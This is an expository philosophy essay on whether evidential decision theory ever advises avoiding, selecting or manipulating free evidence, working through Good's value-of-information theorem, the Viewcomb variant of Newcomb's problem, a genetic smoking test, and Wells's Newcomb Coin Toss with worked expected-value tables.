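# Evidential decision theory and the avoidance, selection and manipulation of evidence

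## What does it mean that free information never hurts?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of rational choice that ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one performs them. For each act, evidentialists suppose that they do it and ask how well they would then expect things to go. Followers of its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), count only what they expect an act to bring about. The two theories agree about most everyday choices but disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Gathering information before deciding is also an act, so it too can be a good or a bad sign. Philosophers have described cases in which an evidentialist would turn down free information, pick a source of evidence knowing which verdict it will support, or pay to rig a signal even though nothing depends on it. These cases are puzzling because of a well-known proof that free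 information never makes a rational agent worse off in expectation.

Wells gives a simple example in *Evidence and Rationalization*. A chooser may take one of two opaque boxes, A and B. One holds $100, the other is empty, and she is 75% confident that the money is in A. Taking A straight away has an expected value of $75, and taking B has an expected value of $25. She may also look inside A before she chooses. If she sees the money she will take A, and if A is empty she will take B, so she is certain to get $100. Looking first therefore has an expected value of $100, even though she will probably see the money in A and take the box she would have taken anyway.

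### The theorem and its proof

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a 1967 note. He showed that deciding after a free observation has at least as high an expected utility as deciding without it, where utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility is strictly higher unless the same act would be best whatever the agent observed.

Let *a* stand for any of the available acts, *K* for any of the states the world might be in, and *e* for any of the possible results of the observation. Write u(*a*, *K*) for the utility of doing *a* in state *K*, and P for the agent's present probabilities. If she chooses now, she picks the act with the highest average utility over the states, so choosing now is worth

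maxₐ Σₖ P(K) u(a, K).

If she looks first and sees *e*, she will judge the acts by P(K | e), the probability of each state given *e*. She does not yet know which result she will see, so she averages over the results:

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₖ P(K | e) u(a, K).

Since P(e) × P(K | e) is just P(K & e), the value of looking equals

Σₑ maxₐ Σₖ P(K & e) u(a, K).

The value of choosing now has almost the same form. Exactly one of the results would occur, so P(K) is the sum of P(K & e) over all of them, and choosing now is worth

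maxₐ Σₑ Σₖ P(K & e) u(a, K).

Skyrms observes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two expressions differ only in the order of the first two operations. Someone who looks takes the best act for each result and then adds over the results, while someone who does not look adds first and then takes the best single act, *a\**. For each result *e*, the best act for *e* contributes at least as much as *a\** does. Adding these inequalities over all the results gives the theorem. The two sums are equal only if *a\** is a best act for every result.

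In Wells's example each entry below is the contribution of an act to expected utility under one result.

| | A turns out full | A turns out empty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Take B | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Take the better box in each case | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the chooser to a government that wants to maximize the nation's total income after tax. It could impose one tax regime everywhere, or it could give each state the regime that is best for that state. Every state does at least as well under its own best regime as under any uniform one, so the nation's total income is at least as high. Each possible observation corresponds to a state in this comparison, and choosing without looking corresponds to imposing a uniform regime.

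The observation need not be decisive. In an example from Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, horses A and B are equally likely to win tomorrow's race, and a bet on either gains $1 if the horse wins and loses $2 if it does not. Without further information, each bet loses 50 cents on average, so it is best not to bet. But A has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain, B has the same chance in sunshine, and an accurate forecast is available. After hearing it, the bettor can back the favoured horse with an expected gain of 25 cents. She will still lose $2 a quarter of the time, whereas she would have lost nothing without the forecast. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which is about expected gains before the information arrives.

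Information from an unreliable source does no harm to a listener who has a sound opinion of how unreliable the source is. A fool's racing tip is worth nothing, but she can ignore it and do what she would have done without it. The statistician L. J. Savage rested the point on this freedom, remarking that "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

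Savage had proved a version of the theorem in 1954, and he was not the first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back through textbooks of the 1960s to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and to an unpublished two-page note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Good was responding to A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer the probability that rests on more evidence if a probability is only a relation between a claim and some body of evidence. Good gave the practical answer that one can expect to do better by acting on the probability that rests on more evidence.

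### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the observation settles a partition, that the agent will update by conditionalization and is certain that she will, that she maximizes expected utility both now and later, that looking is free, and that neither looking nor acting is evidence about the states. Some of these assumptions can fail for non-evidentialists too.

A partition is a set of possibilities exactly one of which is true, such as "A holds the money" and "A is empty". Settling a partition means learning which member is true. The proof relies on the possible results forming a partition when it splits P(K) into the pieces P(K & e). If the results overlapped or left out a possibility, the pieces would not add up to P(K).

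Conditionalization is the standard rule for updating beliefs. When an agent learns *e*, she replaces her old probability for any claim *h* with her old probability for *h* given *e*, which is P(h & e) / P(e). As Neth stresses, the proof that free information never hurts depends on her being confident that she will follow this rule. A person who always conditionalizes but half suspects that she won't may have reason to avoid evidence. In an extreme case that Skyrms borrows from *Star Trek*, a prisoner of the villain Khan expects a worm in her brain to make her update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so she would do well to skip the experiment.

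She must also expect to choose well once she has updated. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser who conditionalizes correctly and then picks the worst act available. The value of looking in Good's proof therefore depends partly on the agent's forecast of what she will choose after each possible result, given the beliefs and preferences she will have then. Decision theorists often call this step-by-step approach sophisticated choice. It works smoothly only if what she cares about stays the same between looking and acting.

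Information is free only if getting it requires no money or time, forgoes no opportunity and causes no distress. So the theorem is no reason to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner or to deliberate at length before braking at a red light, to use Neth's examples. The same acts must also remain available afterwards, with the same payoffs. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, told by Abbott to keep a match dry, checks that it is still dry by lighting it, which leaves him unable to use it later.

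The last assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the notation. Both formulas above give the states the same weights P(K) whichever act the agent is considering, and give the results the weights P(e) whether or not she looks. This is harmless for the two boxes, because nobody supposes that reaching for A is a sign that A is full. If it were a sign, an evidentialist would take that into account.

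### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded

The same assumptions have a consequence for belief. Take any claim *h* and average the probabilities the agent might have for it after the observation, weighting each by how likely she is to end up with it:

Σₑ P(e) P(h | e) = Σₑ P(h & e) = P(h).

Her expected later probability equals her present one. She may be sure that her confidence will change, but she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

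In an example from Wells, two planes carry 50 passengers each, and exactly one of the 100 people has a bomb. Before boarding, a traveller may have one randomly chosen passenger from plane A scanned. The scan has a 99% chance of finding nothing, so she can be nearly certain in advance that it will make plane A look slightly safer than plane B. But finding nothing would only lower the probability that the bomb is on A from 50% to about 49.5%, and there is a 1% chance that the scan will find the bomb and raise that probability to 100%, so the average over the two outcomes is still 50%.

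Some philosophers have thought that people can steer their beliefs by choosing what they read. Derek Parfit suggested that a person who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that this biases the reader's conclusion only if she forgets how she chose the books. A juror who has heard only the prosecution should not yet be much moved, because she knew that the prosecution would present incriminating facts. She should adjust her view according to whether those facts are stronger or weaker than she expected, and she could not have predicted in advance that they would be stronger. Salow sets aside two ways around this result. In one, a person loses information, as when she asks a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular and then forgets that she asked. In the other, her own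 acts are evidence on the question, as smoking is evidence about whether she will get lung cancer.

In the second loophole, looking is itself a sign of whether *h* is true. The average of her later probabilities then equals P(h | look), the probability of *h* given that she looks, which can be higher or lower than P(h). If it is higher, she can foresee that her confidence in *h* will rise on average, but only because she looked.

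The fixed average also explains why Good's theorem is true. In the two-box case, let *p* be the chooser's probability that A holds the money. Her best act is worth 100*p* or 100(1 − *p*), whichever is larger. Plotted against *p*, this value forms a V with its lowest point, 50, where *p* is one half. When *p* is 75%, her best act is worth 75. Looking moves *p* to 0 or 1, and at either end her best act is worth 100. With any finite number of acts, the graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, so spreading out her probability around an unchanged average cannot lower the average value of her best act. Ramsey argued this way in the 1920s, and he already allowed for evidence that shifts the probability of the relevant claim without settling it.

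Skyrms uses the idea to extend the theorem to experiences from which the agent learns no definite proposition, such as a glimpse in bad light. The agent must trust her later self, in the sense that if she supposes that her later probability for a claim will be some number, her present probability for the claim on that supposition is the same number. Ulysses lacked this trust. He expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, but he did not take this as a reason to think they were safe, so he arranged to be unable to act on his later belief.

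### How evidential and causal theorists value an act

To see what becomes of the theorem for an evidentialist, let *K* now stand for a full description of the factors outside the agent's influence. The two theories then differ in a single term:

EDT: V(A) = Σₖ P(K | A) u(A, K)

CDT: U(A) = Σₖ P(K) u(A, K)

Evidentialists weight each *K* by its probability given the act. Causalists, the followers of CDT, weight it by its unconditional probability, because nothing the agent does now can change *K*. Where the act and *K* leave the outcome to chance, u(A, K) is an average over outcomes, which both sides calculate in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew the distinction in 1978, took V to measure an act's news value and U to measure its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals.

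The restriction on *K* matters to causalists. Wells imagines a man called Al who enjoys smoking a little, dreads cancer, and believes that smoking causes it. A causalist's *K* has to describe how Al's getting cancer depends on what he does, because he can influence whether he gets it. If the states were simply "cancer" and "no cancer", with fixed probabilities, smoking would come out as the better choice, since in each state he is better off for having smoked. An evidentialist doesn't need this restriction, because V comes out the same whichever partition one uses to calculate it, as Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*.

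Both theories can advise Al against smoking, since smoking is a cause as well as a sign of cancer. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

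| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 60% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. For an evidentialist, taking one box is worth 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000, and taking both is worth 0.4 × 1,001,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 401,000, so she takes one box. She would do the same with a far weaker predictor, because one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the million is at least slightly more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by a margin of more than 0.1 percentage points.

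A causalist assigns the same probability *x* to a full box whichever act she considers. One box is then worth 1,000,000*x* and both are worth 1,000,000*x* + 1,000, so she takes both. Whether or not the money is there, two boxes hold $1,000 more than one. Evidentialists reply that people who take one box tend to leave richer. Causalists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, accused evidentialists of following "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters they can't control.

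An evidentialist can still reason step by step about whether to look. Following Wells's formula, she values looking at

Σₑ P(e | look) maxₐ Σₖ P(K | a & e) u(a, K).

With the two boxes that held $100 between them, this still gives 100. But Good's proof no longer covers every case. The possible results of looking have probabilities P(e | a) if she does *a* now without looking, and P(e | look) if she looks. Good compares the acts result by result, which proves the theorem only when each result has the same probability on both sides. These probabilities may differ when her act is evidence about the state of the world.

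### Avoiding, selecting and manipulating evidence

Besides gathering evidence and following it, an agent might avoid, select or manipulate it. She avoids evidence if she declines an observation she could have made for free. She selects it if she chooses which of several observations to make according to the verdict each would support. She manipulates it if she interferes with the source so that it gives the signal she wants regardless of the facts. Under Good's assumptions, she gains nothing by doing any of these.

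The claim about avoidance is the theorem itself. Wells illustrates selection with a student who has a test tomorrow, ought to study, and would like to find evidence that she need not. She could consult a record of how earlier students fared with and without studying. It might show that studying makes no difference, but she cannot count on that, because if she were already confident of it, she would have no duty to study. Suppose that slacking off would be better than studying after every result the record might show. Then adding up over the results, as in Good's proof, makes slacking off better even before she opens the record. No free inquiry is therefore certain to overturn her present ranking of two acts, or even to break a tie between them in a direction she can foresee.

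Manipulation fails for a simpler reason. If a driver jams her fuel gauge at "full" and remembers doing so, she learns nothing from the reading. She was already certain what it would be, so conditionalizing on it leaves her probabilities unchanged, and she loses the information a working gauge would have given her. If an evidentialist's choice to look or to tamper is itself evidence of how much fuel is in the tank, she also has to take that into account.

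## Why would an evidentialist pay not to look?

In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Wells calls Viewcomb, the agent may look inside the opaque box to see whether it holds the $1,000,000 before she takes one box or both. The boxes and the predictor are the same as in the original problem, and the predictor foresaw only how many boxes she would end up taking. In Skyrms's version, the experimenter warns her that the predictions are just as accurate for people who have the option of looking.

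A causalist takes both boxes whether she looks or not, so she would pay neither to look nor to avoid looking. An evidentialist who could not look would take only the opaque box. If she looks, she knows what the box contains, so her choice is no longer a sign of its contents. She then takes both boxes for the extra $1,000, whether the opaque one is full or empty. She can work this out in advance, so looking is a sign that she will take both boxes, and therefore that the opaque box is empty.

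Wells considers a predictor that is right 60% of the time. The evidentialist is certain to take both boxes if she looks, so her probability of finding the money if she looks is the probability that it is there given that she takes both, which is 40%. Looking is therefore worth $401,000 to her, the same as taking both boxes unseen, while taking only the opaque box unseen is worth $600,000. So she turns down the free look, and if she values money in proportion to its amount, she would pay up to $199,000 to avoid it. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells attaches a fee to choosing without looking and calculates that an evidentialist who thinks the predictor is 90% reliable would pay as much as $799,000.

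For a predictor with reliability *r*, her highest acceptable fee is 1,000,000 × (2*r* − 1) − 1,000 dollars.

| Predictor's reliability | One box, unseen | Looking first | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 | $499,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |

The fee is positive whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

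Gibbard and Harper discussed a version of the problem in 1978, in the paper that separated news value from efficacy. In 1980 Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz published a study of betting and information in the theory of Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT. Skyrms credits their study and his own 1982 work with showing that Good's theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory, and his 1990 essay illustrates this with a peek under the opaque box. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) calls the case Optional Newcomb. In its version, the experimenters will reveal what is in the box unless the agent pays them $1.

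### The step that fails in Good's proof

Good's proof compares the acts one result at a time, and in Viewcomb every comparison favours looking. The last two columns below show the average payoffs if the chance that the box is full is 60% and 40%, respectively.

| | Box full | Box empty | Average if 60% full | Average if 40% full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box unseen | 1,000,000 | 0 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
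| Look, then take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 601,000 | 401,000 |

In either column, looking comes out $1,000 ahead, as the theorem requires. But the evidentialist uses a different column for each option. For taking the opaque box unseen, she uses the probability that it is full given that she does so (60%), and for looking, she uses the probability that it is full given that she looks (40%). She therefore compares the $600,000 in the top row with the $401,000 in the bottom row.

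The same thing can happen in any problem with this form. Let *b* be the act she would choose without looking. Its value to an evidentialist is an average over the results she would have seen had she looked:

V(b) = Σₑ P(e | b) Σₖ P(K | b & e) u(b, K).

If she looks, sees *e* and then does *a*, she should judge *a* by the probability of each state given all three facts. So looking is worth

V(look) = Σₑ P(e | look) maxₐ Σₖ P(K | look & e & a) u(a, K).

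Wells's formula leaves "look" out of the inner sum, on the assumption that once the agent knows the result, the fact that she looked is no further evidence about the states.

Good's theorem holds again if two equalities are true for every result *e* and every state *K*:

P(e | look) = P(e | b)

P(K | look & e & b) = P(K | b & e).

The first means that she expects each result with the same probability whether she looks or does *b* at once. The second means that looking adds no further evidence about the states when she goes on to do *b*. The proof takes three steps. After any result, the best act is at least as good as *b*, so

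V(look) ≥ Σₑ P(e | look) Σₖ P(K | look & e & b) u(b, K).

Substituting the two equalities turns the right-hand side into

Σₑ P(e | b) Σₖ P(K | b & e) u(b, K),

which is V(b). Looking is therefore at least as good as doing *b* at once, and it is strictly better if some possible result would make another act better than *b*. In Viewcomb the second equality holds, since nothing about her conduct can change the odds on a box she has already seen into. Only the first fails.

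Decision theorists often describe the missing assumption as act-state independence, meaning that the agent's acts are not evidence about the states. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), for example, lists it among the requirements of Good's theorem. The two equalities are a weaker requirement. Suppose a fair coin decided which of two machines made the prediction in Newcomb's problem, one that is right 90% of the time or one that guesses at random, and the agent can read a label that identifies the machine. Taking one box without reading the label is worth 700,000, the average of 900,000 and 500,000. If she reads it, she will take one box if the machine is the accurate one, for 900,000, and both boxes if it is the guessing one, for 501,000. Reading the label is therefore worth 700,500. Her choice of boxes is still evidence about whether the opaque one contains money, but neither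 reading the label nor taking one box is evidence about which machine made the prediction. So even in a Newcomb problem an evidentialist can have reason to accept free information.

The news that she will look is worse for an evidentialist or less bad depending on how much she infers from it about her future. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, distinguish two forms of EDT for agents who act several times, according to whether the agent treats only her next act or her whole future policy as evidence about what she will observe.

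An agent of the second kind immediately counts her later two-boxing against looking, which gives Wells's figure of 401,000. An agent who conditions only on looking has to forecast what she will do afterwards. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, she will give the money a 50% chance of being there and value looking at 501,000, which is still less than 600,000. With a 60% reliable predictor, she would agree to look only if she thought her chance of later taking both boxes was 0.5% or less, and an evidentialist who knows her own theory has no grounds for such a forecast.

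### A genetic test instead of a predictor

The same structure can arise without anyone making predictions. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) describes a standard example in which a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers get cancer more often, but only because more of them carry the gene. Among carriers, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to get cancer, and the same is true among non-carriers.

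Suppose a woman deciding whether to smoke can first take a free test for the gene. Half the population carries it, including 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers. Half of carriers get cancer, as do a tenth of non-carriers. She counts cancer as a loss of 100 and the pleasure of smoking as a gain of 5. If she treats her own choice as the same sort of evidence as other people's, her chance of cancer is 42% if she smokes and 18% if she abstains. Without the test, smoking is worth −42 + 5 = −37 and abstaining is worth −18, so she abstains.

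| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | −37 | −18 |
| Test shows the gene | −45 | −50 |
| Test shows no gene | −5 | −10 |

Once she knows whether she carries the gene, smoking is no further evidence about cancer, so smoking is better by 5 after either result. She can therefore foresee that she will smoke if she takes the test. If this makes her 80% confident that she is a carrier, the expected utility of taking the test is 0.8 × (−45) + 0.2 × (−5) = −37. She would rather stay ignorant and abstain from smoking, and she would give up as much as 19 units of utility to do so.

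The 80% figure is open to doubt, because an evidentialist who takes the test goes on to smoke whether or not she has the gene, so her smoking may not indicate the gene as it does in other people. In Viewcomb, Skyrms rules out this doubt by stipulating that the predictor is accurate about people who can look, but we can't assume the same of a gene. Even with some doubt about the figure, she would still refuse the test. If she thinks that taking it isn't evidence of anything and puts her chance of being a carrier at 50%, the test is worth −25, which is still worse than −18. She would accept it only if she thought that people in her position who take it have at most a 32.5% chance of carrying the gene.

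A more serious difficulty is that abstaining may not be good news. Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that a gene of this kind would work by giving people an urge to smoke, often called a "tickle". As Vassend explains, once the agent has noticed the urge, her decision gives her no further evidence about the gene. She then smokes without the test, just as a causalist would, and both equalities hold, so the test does her no harm. The example therefore works only if the agent cannot already tell from her desires how likely she is to have the gene.

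Eells and Jeffrey both hoped to rescue EDT from its odd verdicts by suggesting that if an agent takes account of what she has learned in deliberating, including which act she is about to choose, her act will no longer be evidence for her about the state of the world. Skyrms doubts this, and objects that even if it were true, it would not follow that an evidentialist should take account of what she has learned. Her knowledge of her own deliberation is free information as well. If she expects that using it would lead her to take both boxes, she may have the same reason to ignore it as she has to leave the opaque box closed.

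### Why she wants to bind her later self

In Viewcomb, the evidentialist pays to avoid the choice she would make after looking, not to avoid seeing an empty box. To see this, suppose that she can first commit herself irrevocably to taking only the opaque box, and that the predictor is 60% reliable about people who do so. She may then look inside before she collects it. Looking and not looking are then both worth 600,000, so she would not pay a cent to avoid looking, even though there is a 40% chance that she will see an empty box and have to take it.

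According to Isaacs and Levinstein, the agent would rather pay nothing and commit her later self to one-boxing. She can't, so she pays to keep her later self ignorant, because an ignorant evidentialist takes one box of her own accord. They consider the case awkward for EDT, but less damaging than one in which an evidentialist pays to rig a signal even though she has no later choice to protect.

### Is it reasonable self-control?

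People often restrict their future options because they distrust what they will do, sometimes by avoiding information. A man trying to save money might reasonably avoid finding out what is on sale. An evidentialist could say that her refusal to look is no stranger than this, given that she thinks taking both boxes would be a mistake.

Ahmed and Salow report two defences of people who pay to avoid information because they dislike risk in a way that standard expected utility theory forbids. Both also fit Viewcomb. The first is that the fee is not wasted, because the cheaper alternative was never really available. The evidentialist would like to take one box without paying, but she knows that if she does not pay she will look and take both. The second, more radical defence is that standards of rationality apply to a person only at a single time. Two prisoners who each act rationally can bring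 about a result that is worse for both, and a person's earlier and later selves might do the same without either being irrational.

If these defences succeed, they show that she is not simply throwing money away. But her case differs from ordinary self-control, in which people distrust their later beliefs or desires. Ulysses feared that the sirens would give him false beliefs, and the man who avoids the sales fears that he will give in to a passing temptation. The evidentialist expects her later beliefs about the box to be true, and she will still have the same desires and decide by the same theory. She even agrees in advance with each choice she might make after looking, whereas Ulysses would not agree to steer for the rocks on the supposition that he had heard the song. If asked now which act would be better supposing the box is empty, she will say that she should take both, and she will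 say the same supposing it is full.

The evidentialist doesn't want to be someone who will take both boxes whatever she sees, because such people usually find the opaque box empty. She can treat her choice as a sign of what is in the box only until she looks, because after that she already knows. She applies EDT correctly both before and after looking, and the conflict between her earlier and later preferences comes from the theory itself. Wells, who rejects EDT, grants that its advice here is at least self-reinforcing. An evidentialist adviser would recommend taking one box, admit that she would recommend taking both after looking, and for that reason recommend not looking.

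So the appeal to self-control is only as strong as the case for one-boxing. Someone who already thinks one-boxing is right can see the fee as what she pays to make sure she does it. A causalist will think the same person is paying up to $799,000 to stop herself from doing the sensible thing, though whether people who pay end up poorer is a separate question.

Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, showed that a causalist may also turn down a free observation if a symptomatic act might influence her later choices, but that she will never do so if she can control those choices. Such control would also remove the evidentialist's motive for not looking in Viewcomb, since she could look and still take one box.

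## Does avoiding information leave evidentialists poorer?

In Viewcomb, evidentialists pay not to look and still end up far richer than causalists. With a 90% reliable predictor and a $1,000 fee, they average $899,000, against $101,000 for causalists. One-boxers have long cited this kind of gap as an argument against CDT. The argument takes its name from their taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which David Lewis reported in 1981. One-boxers say that if everyone can foresee that one theory's followers will do better on average, that theory gives the better advice.

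Causalists answer that the predictor favours one type of person. Wells compares Newcomb's problem to a game in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tended to take one box and everyone else took two, one-boxers would be much richer, yet each of them would have thrown away $1,000. Likewise, a predictor who relies on brain scans enriches people with a certain kind of brain before they choose. Viewcomb gives another reason to doubt that whoever ends up richer chose more rationally. A person who looked and then took only the opaque box, whatever she saw in it, would do even better than the evidentialist, because she would get the same favourable predictions without paying the fee. Yet evidentialists and causalists agree that leaving the $1,000 behind after looking would be foolish.

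Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges the claim that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. He adapts an example from the free-will debate in which a neurosurgeon, Black, monitors Jones's brain. In Ahmed's version, Jones may press one of two buttons on a machine. Button M does nothing by itself, and button O pays him $1,000. Jones never decides to press M unless a certain pattern has appeared in his brain. If Black detects the pattern, he sets the machine to pay an extra $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Pressing M therefore corresponds to taking one box. Ahmed argues that Jones has an opportunity to get the million because he can press M and cannot do so without getting it. The argument applies only to people who think that Black's readiness to interfere removes opportunities in the original free-will examples. A causalist could also deny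 that Jones can press M when the pattern has not appeared, though Ahmed argues that he can.

### Betting on the Yankees and the Red Sox

To turn the taunt against evidentialists, causalists need a case in which evidentialists foreseeably end up poorer. Arntzenius (2007) proposed one in *No Regrets*, which defends the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. In his example, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and before each game a bettor must choose one of two bets.

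| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Just before a bettor chooses, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games announces whether she will win her bet. If an evidentialist hears that she will win, she values the Red Sox bet at $2 and the Yankees bet at $1. If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose $1 by betting on the Red Sox and $2 by betting on the Yankees. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius assumes that a causalist still treats the Yankees as 90% likely to win, since the announcement does not name the winning team. The causalist therefore always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

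Ahmed and Price (2011) object in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* that the example is subtly incoherent and averages the returns over the wrong population of bets. As Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed develops the second objection by arguing that what matters is what a bettor can foresee from the evidence she has when she chooses. Those who back the Red Sox do better both among people who have heard that they will win and among people who have heard that they will lose. Before the announcement a bettor should expect the Yankees bet to do better, but at that time an evidentialist would choose it too.

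Wells accepts that the argument fails and tries to repair it by letting the bettor pay before the season to stop the predictor's announcements. An evidentialist would pay up to $1.40 a game, the difference between gaining and losing 70 cents. But a causalist who understands her own reasoning would also pay. If she hears that she will lose and is confident that she will back the Yankees, she must also be confident that the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. If she then expects to back the Red Sox, the Yankees look better again. Arntzenius avoids this instability by assuming that the causalist has no beliefs about which bet she will make. Without that assumption, she cannot count on backing the Yankees after every announcement, so she pays to stop the announcements and ends up no richer than the evidentialist.

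### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells's own case avoids both difficulties. A box contains either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The player must take the box, either for free or by paying $3,000. Paying does not improve the contents. After the toss, a predictor foresees whether she will pay and then turns a light on or off.

| | Predicted to buy | Predicted to take it for free |
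|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | On or off, by a second coin toss | On |
| Invoice in the box | Off | On or off, by a second coin toss |

The player may look at the light for free before deciding, or she may pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

If she does not see the light, her choice is no evidence about the coin. Taking the box for free is then worth $1,000 on average and buying it is worth −$2,000, so evidentialists and causalists both take it for free. But the light depends on the coin and the prediction together, so once she has seen it, her choice becomes evidence about what is in the box.

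Suppose she regards the predictor as perfect and sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor must have foreseen that, and the light would have been off if the box had held the invoice. She can therefore be certain that the box holds the check, and buying it is worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the predictor must have foreseen that, and the light is always on when the box holds the check and on half the time when it holds the invoice. The probability of the check is then two-thirds, and taking the box for free is worth about $2,667.

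If the light is off, a box that is bought has a one-third chance of containing the check, and a box that is taken for free certainly contains the invoice.

| | Buy | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Light unseen, before any fee | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

An evidentialist would therefore buy the box whatever the light showed. She foresees this, so looking is worth −$2,000 to her, while paying the $2,000 fee and then taking the box for free is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. She pays the fee, and would pay up to $3,000. For a causalist, taking the box for free is $3,000 better than buying it, however likely she thinks the check is. She has no reason to avoid the light, never buys the box, and gains $1,000 on average.

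In an appendix, Wells repeats the calculation for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. He gets $2,900 for buying and $2,700 for taking the box for free when the light is on, and −$3,700 and −$3,900 when it is off. He rounds the probabilities, and without rounding the four figures are about $2,902, $2,678, −$3,678 and −$3,902, so an evidentialist would still buy in both cases. But the predictor does have to be very good. If its reliability is *r*, then after either signal buying beats taking the box for free by

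10,000 × (2*r* − 1) / (3 + 4*r* − 4*r*²) − 3,000 dollars.

This is positive only if *r* is above about 96.8%. With a 90% reliable predictor and these prices, an evidentialist would take the box for free after looking, so would not pay to avoid the light. The problem returns if the box's price is lower, for instance $2,000.

Unlike in Viewcomb, looking is not bad news about what is in the box, because the chance of a check is 50% whether she looks or not. Looking is bad news only because it means she will go on to spend $3,000 on a box she could have had for nothing. The coin gives causalists no advantage, so Wells concludes that evidentialists are poorer here because they choose badly.

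An evidentialist might blame her loss on being unable to commit herself. If she could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, she would, and she would do as well as the causalist. Wells replies that the causalist cannot commit herself either and still does better, so their shared inability cannot explain the gap. He grants that a bad result would not count against any particular theory if every theory needed commitment to avoid it, but CDT avoids this one without commitment.

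### Is it a fair comparison?

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists with the same opportunities. He argues that the example can yield four different problems, that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, and that they typically have better opportunities to make money. He adds that in another case causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up worse off.

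One way to test the claim is to go through the four choices a player might face in the game. The player may have to choose whether to look at the light, and whether to buy the box after seeing the light on, after seeing it off, or after paying not to see it. These may not be the same as Ahmed's four problems.

After paying the fee, evidentialists and causalists do the same thing and get the same average return. When the light is on, evidentialists buy the box and average $3,000, while causalists take it for free and average $2,667. When the light is off, evidentialists lose an average of $3,667 and causalists lose $4,000. So evidentialists average $333 more than causalists whichever signal they see. A causalist will reply that the buyers had better luck. With the light on, every buyer's box held a check that she could have taken for free, whereas a third of the people who took the box for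 free got an invoice.

Whether a player chooses to look depends on what she expects to do next. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that a causalist would also pay the fee if she thought she would become an evidentialist before the second choice. An evidentialist would not pay if she were certain that she would take the box for free after looking. Players who expect to act the same way later therefore agree about the fee.

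Among people with the same evidence, then, evidentialists do at least as well in all four choices. Yet overall, people who look and buy average −$2,000, while people who look and take the box for free average $1,000. This happens because only a quarter of the buyers see the light on, compared with three-quarters of the others. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The baseball bets have the same structure. Red Sox bettors do better both among people who hear that they will win their bets and among people who hear that they will lose, but 90% of Red Sox bettors hear that they will lose.

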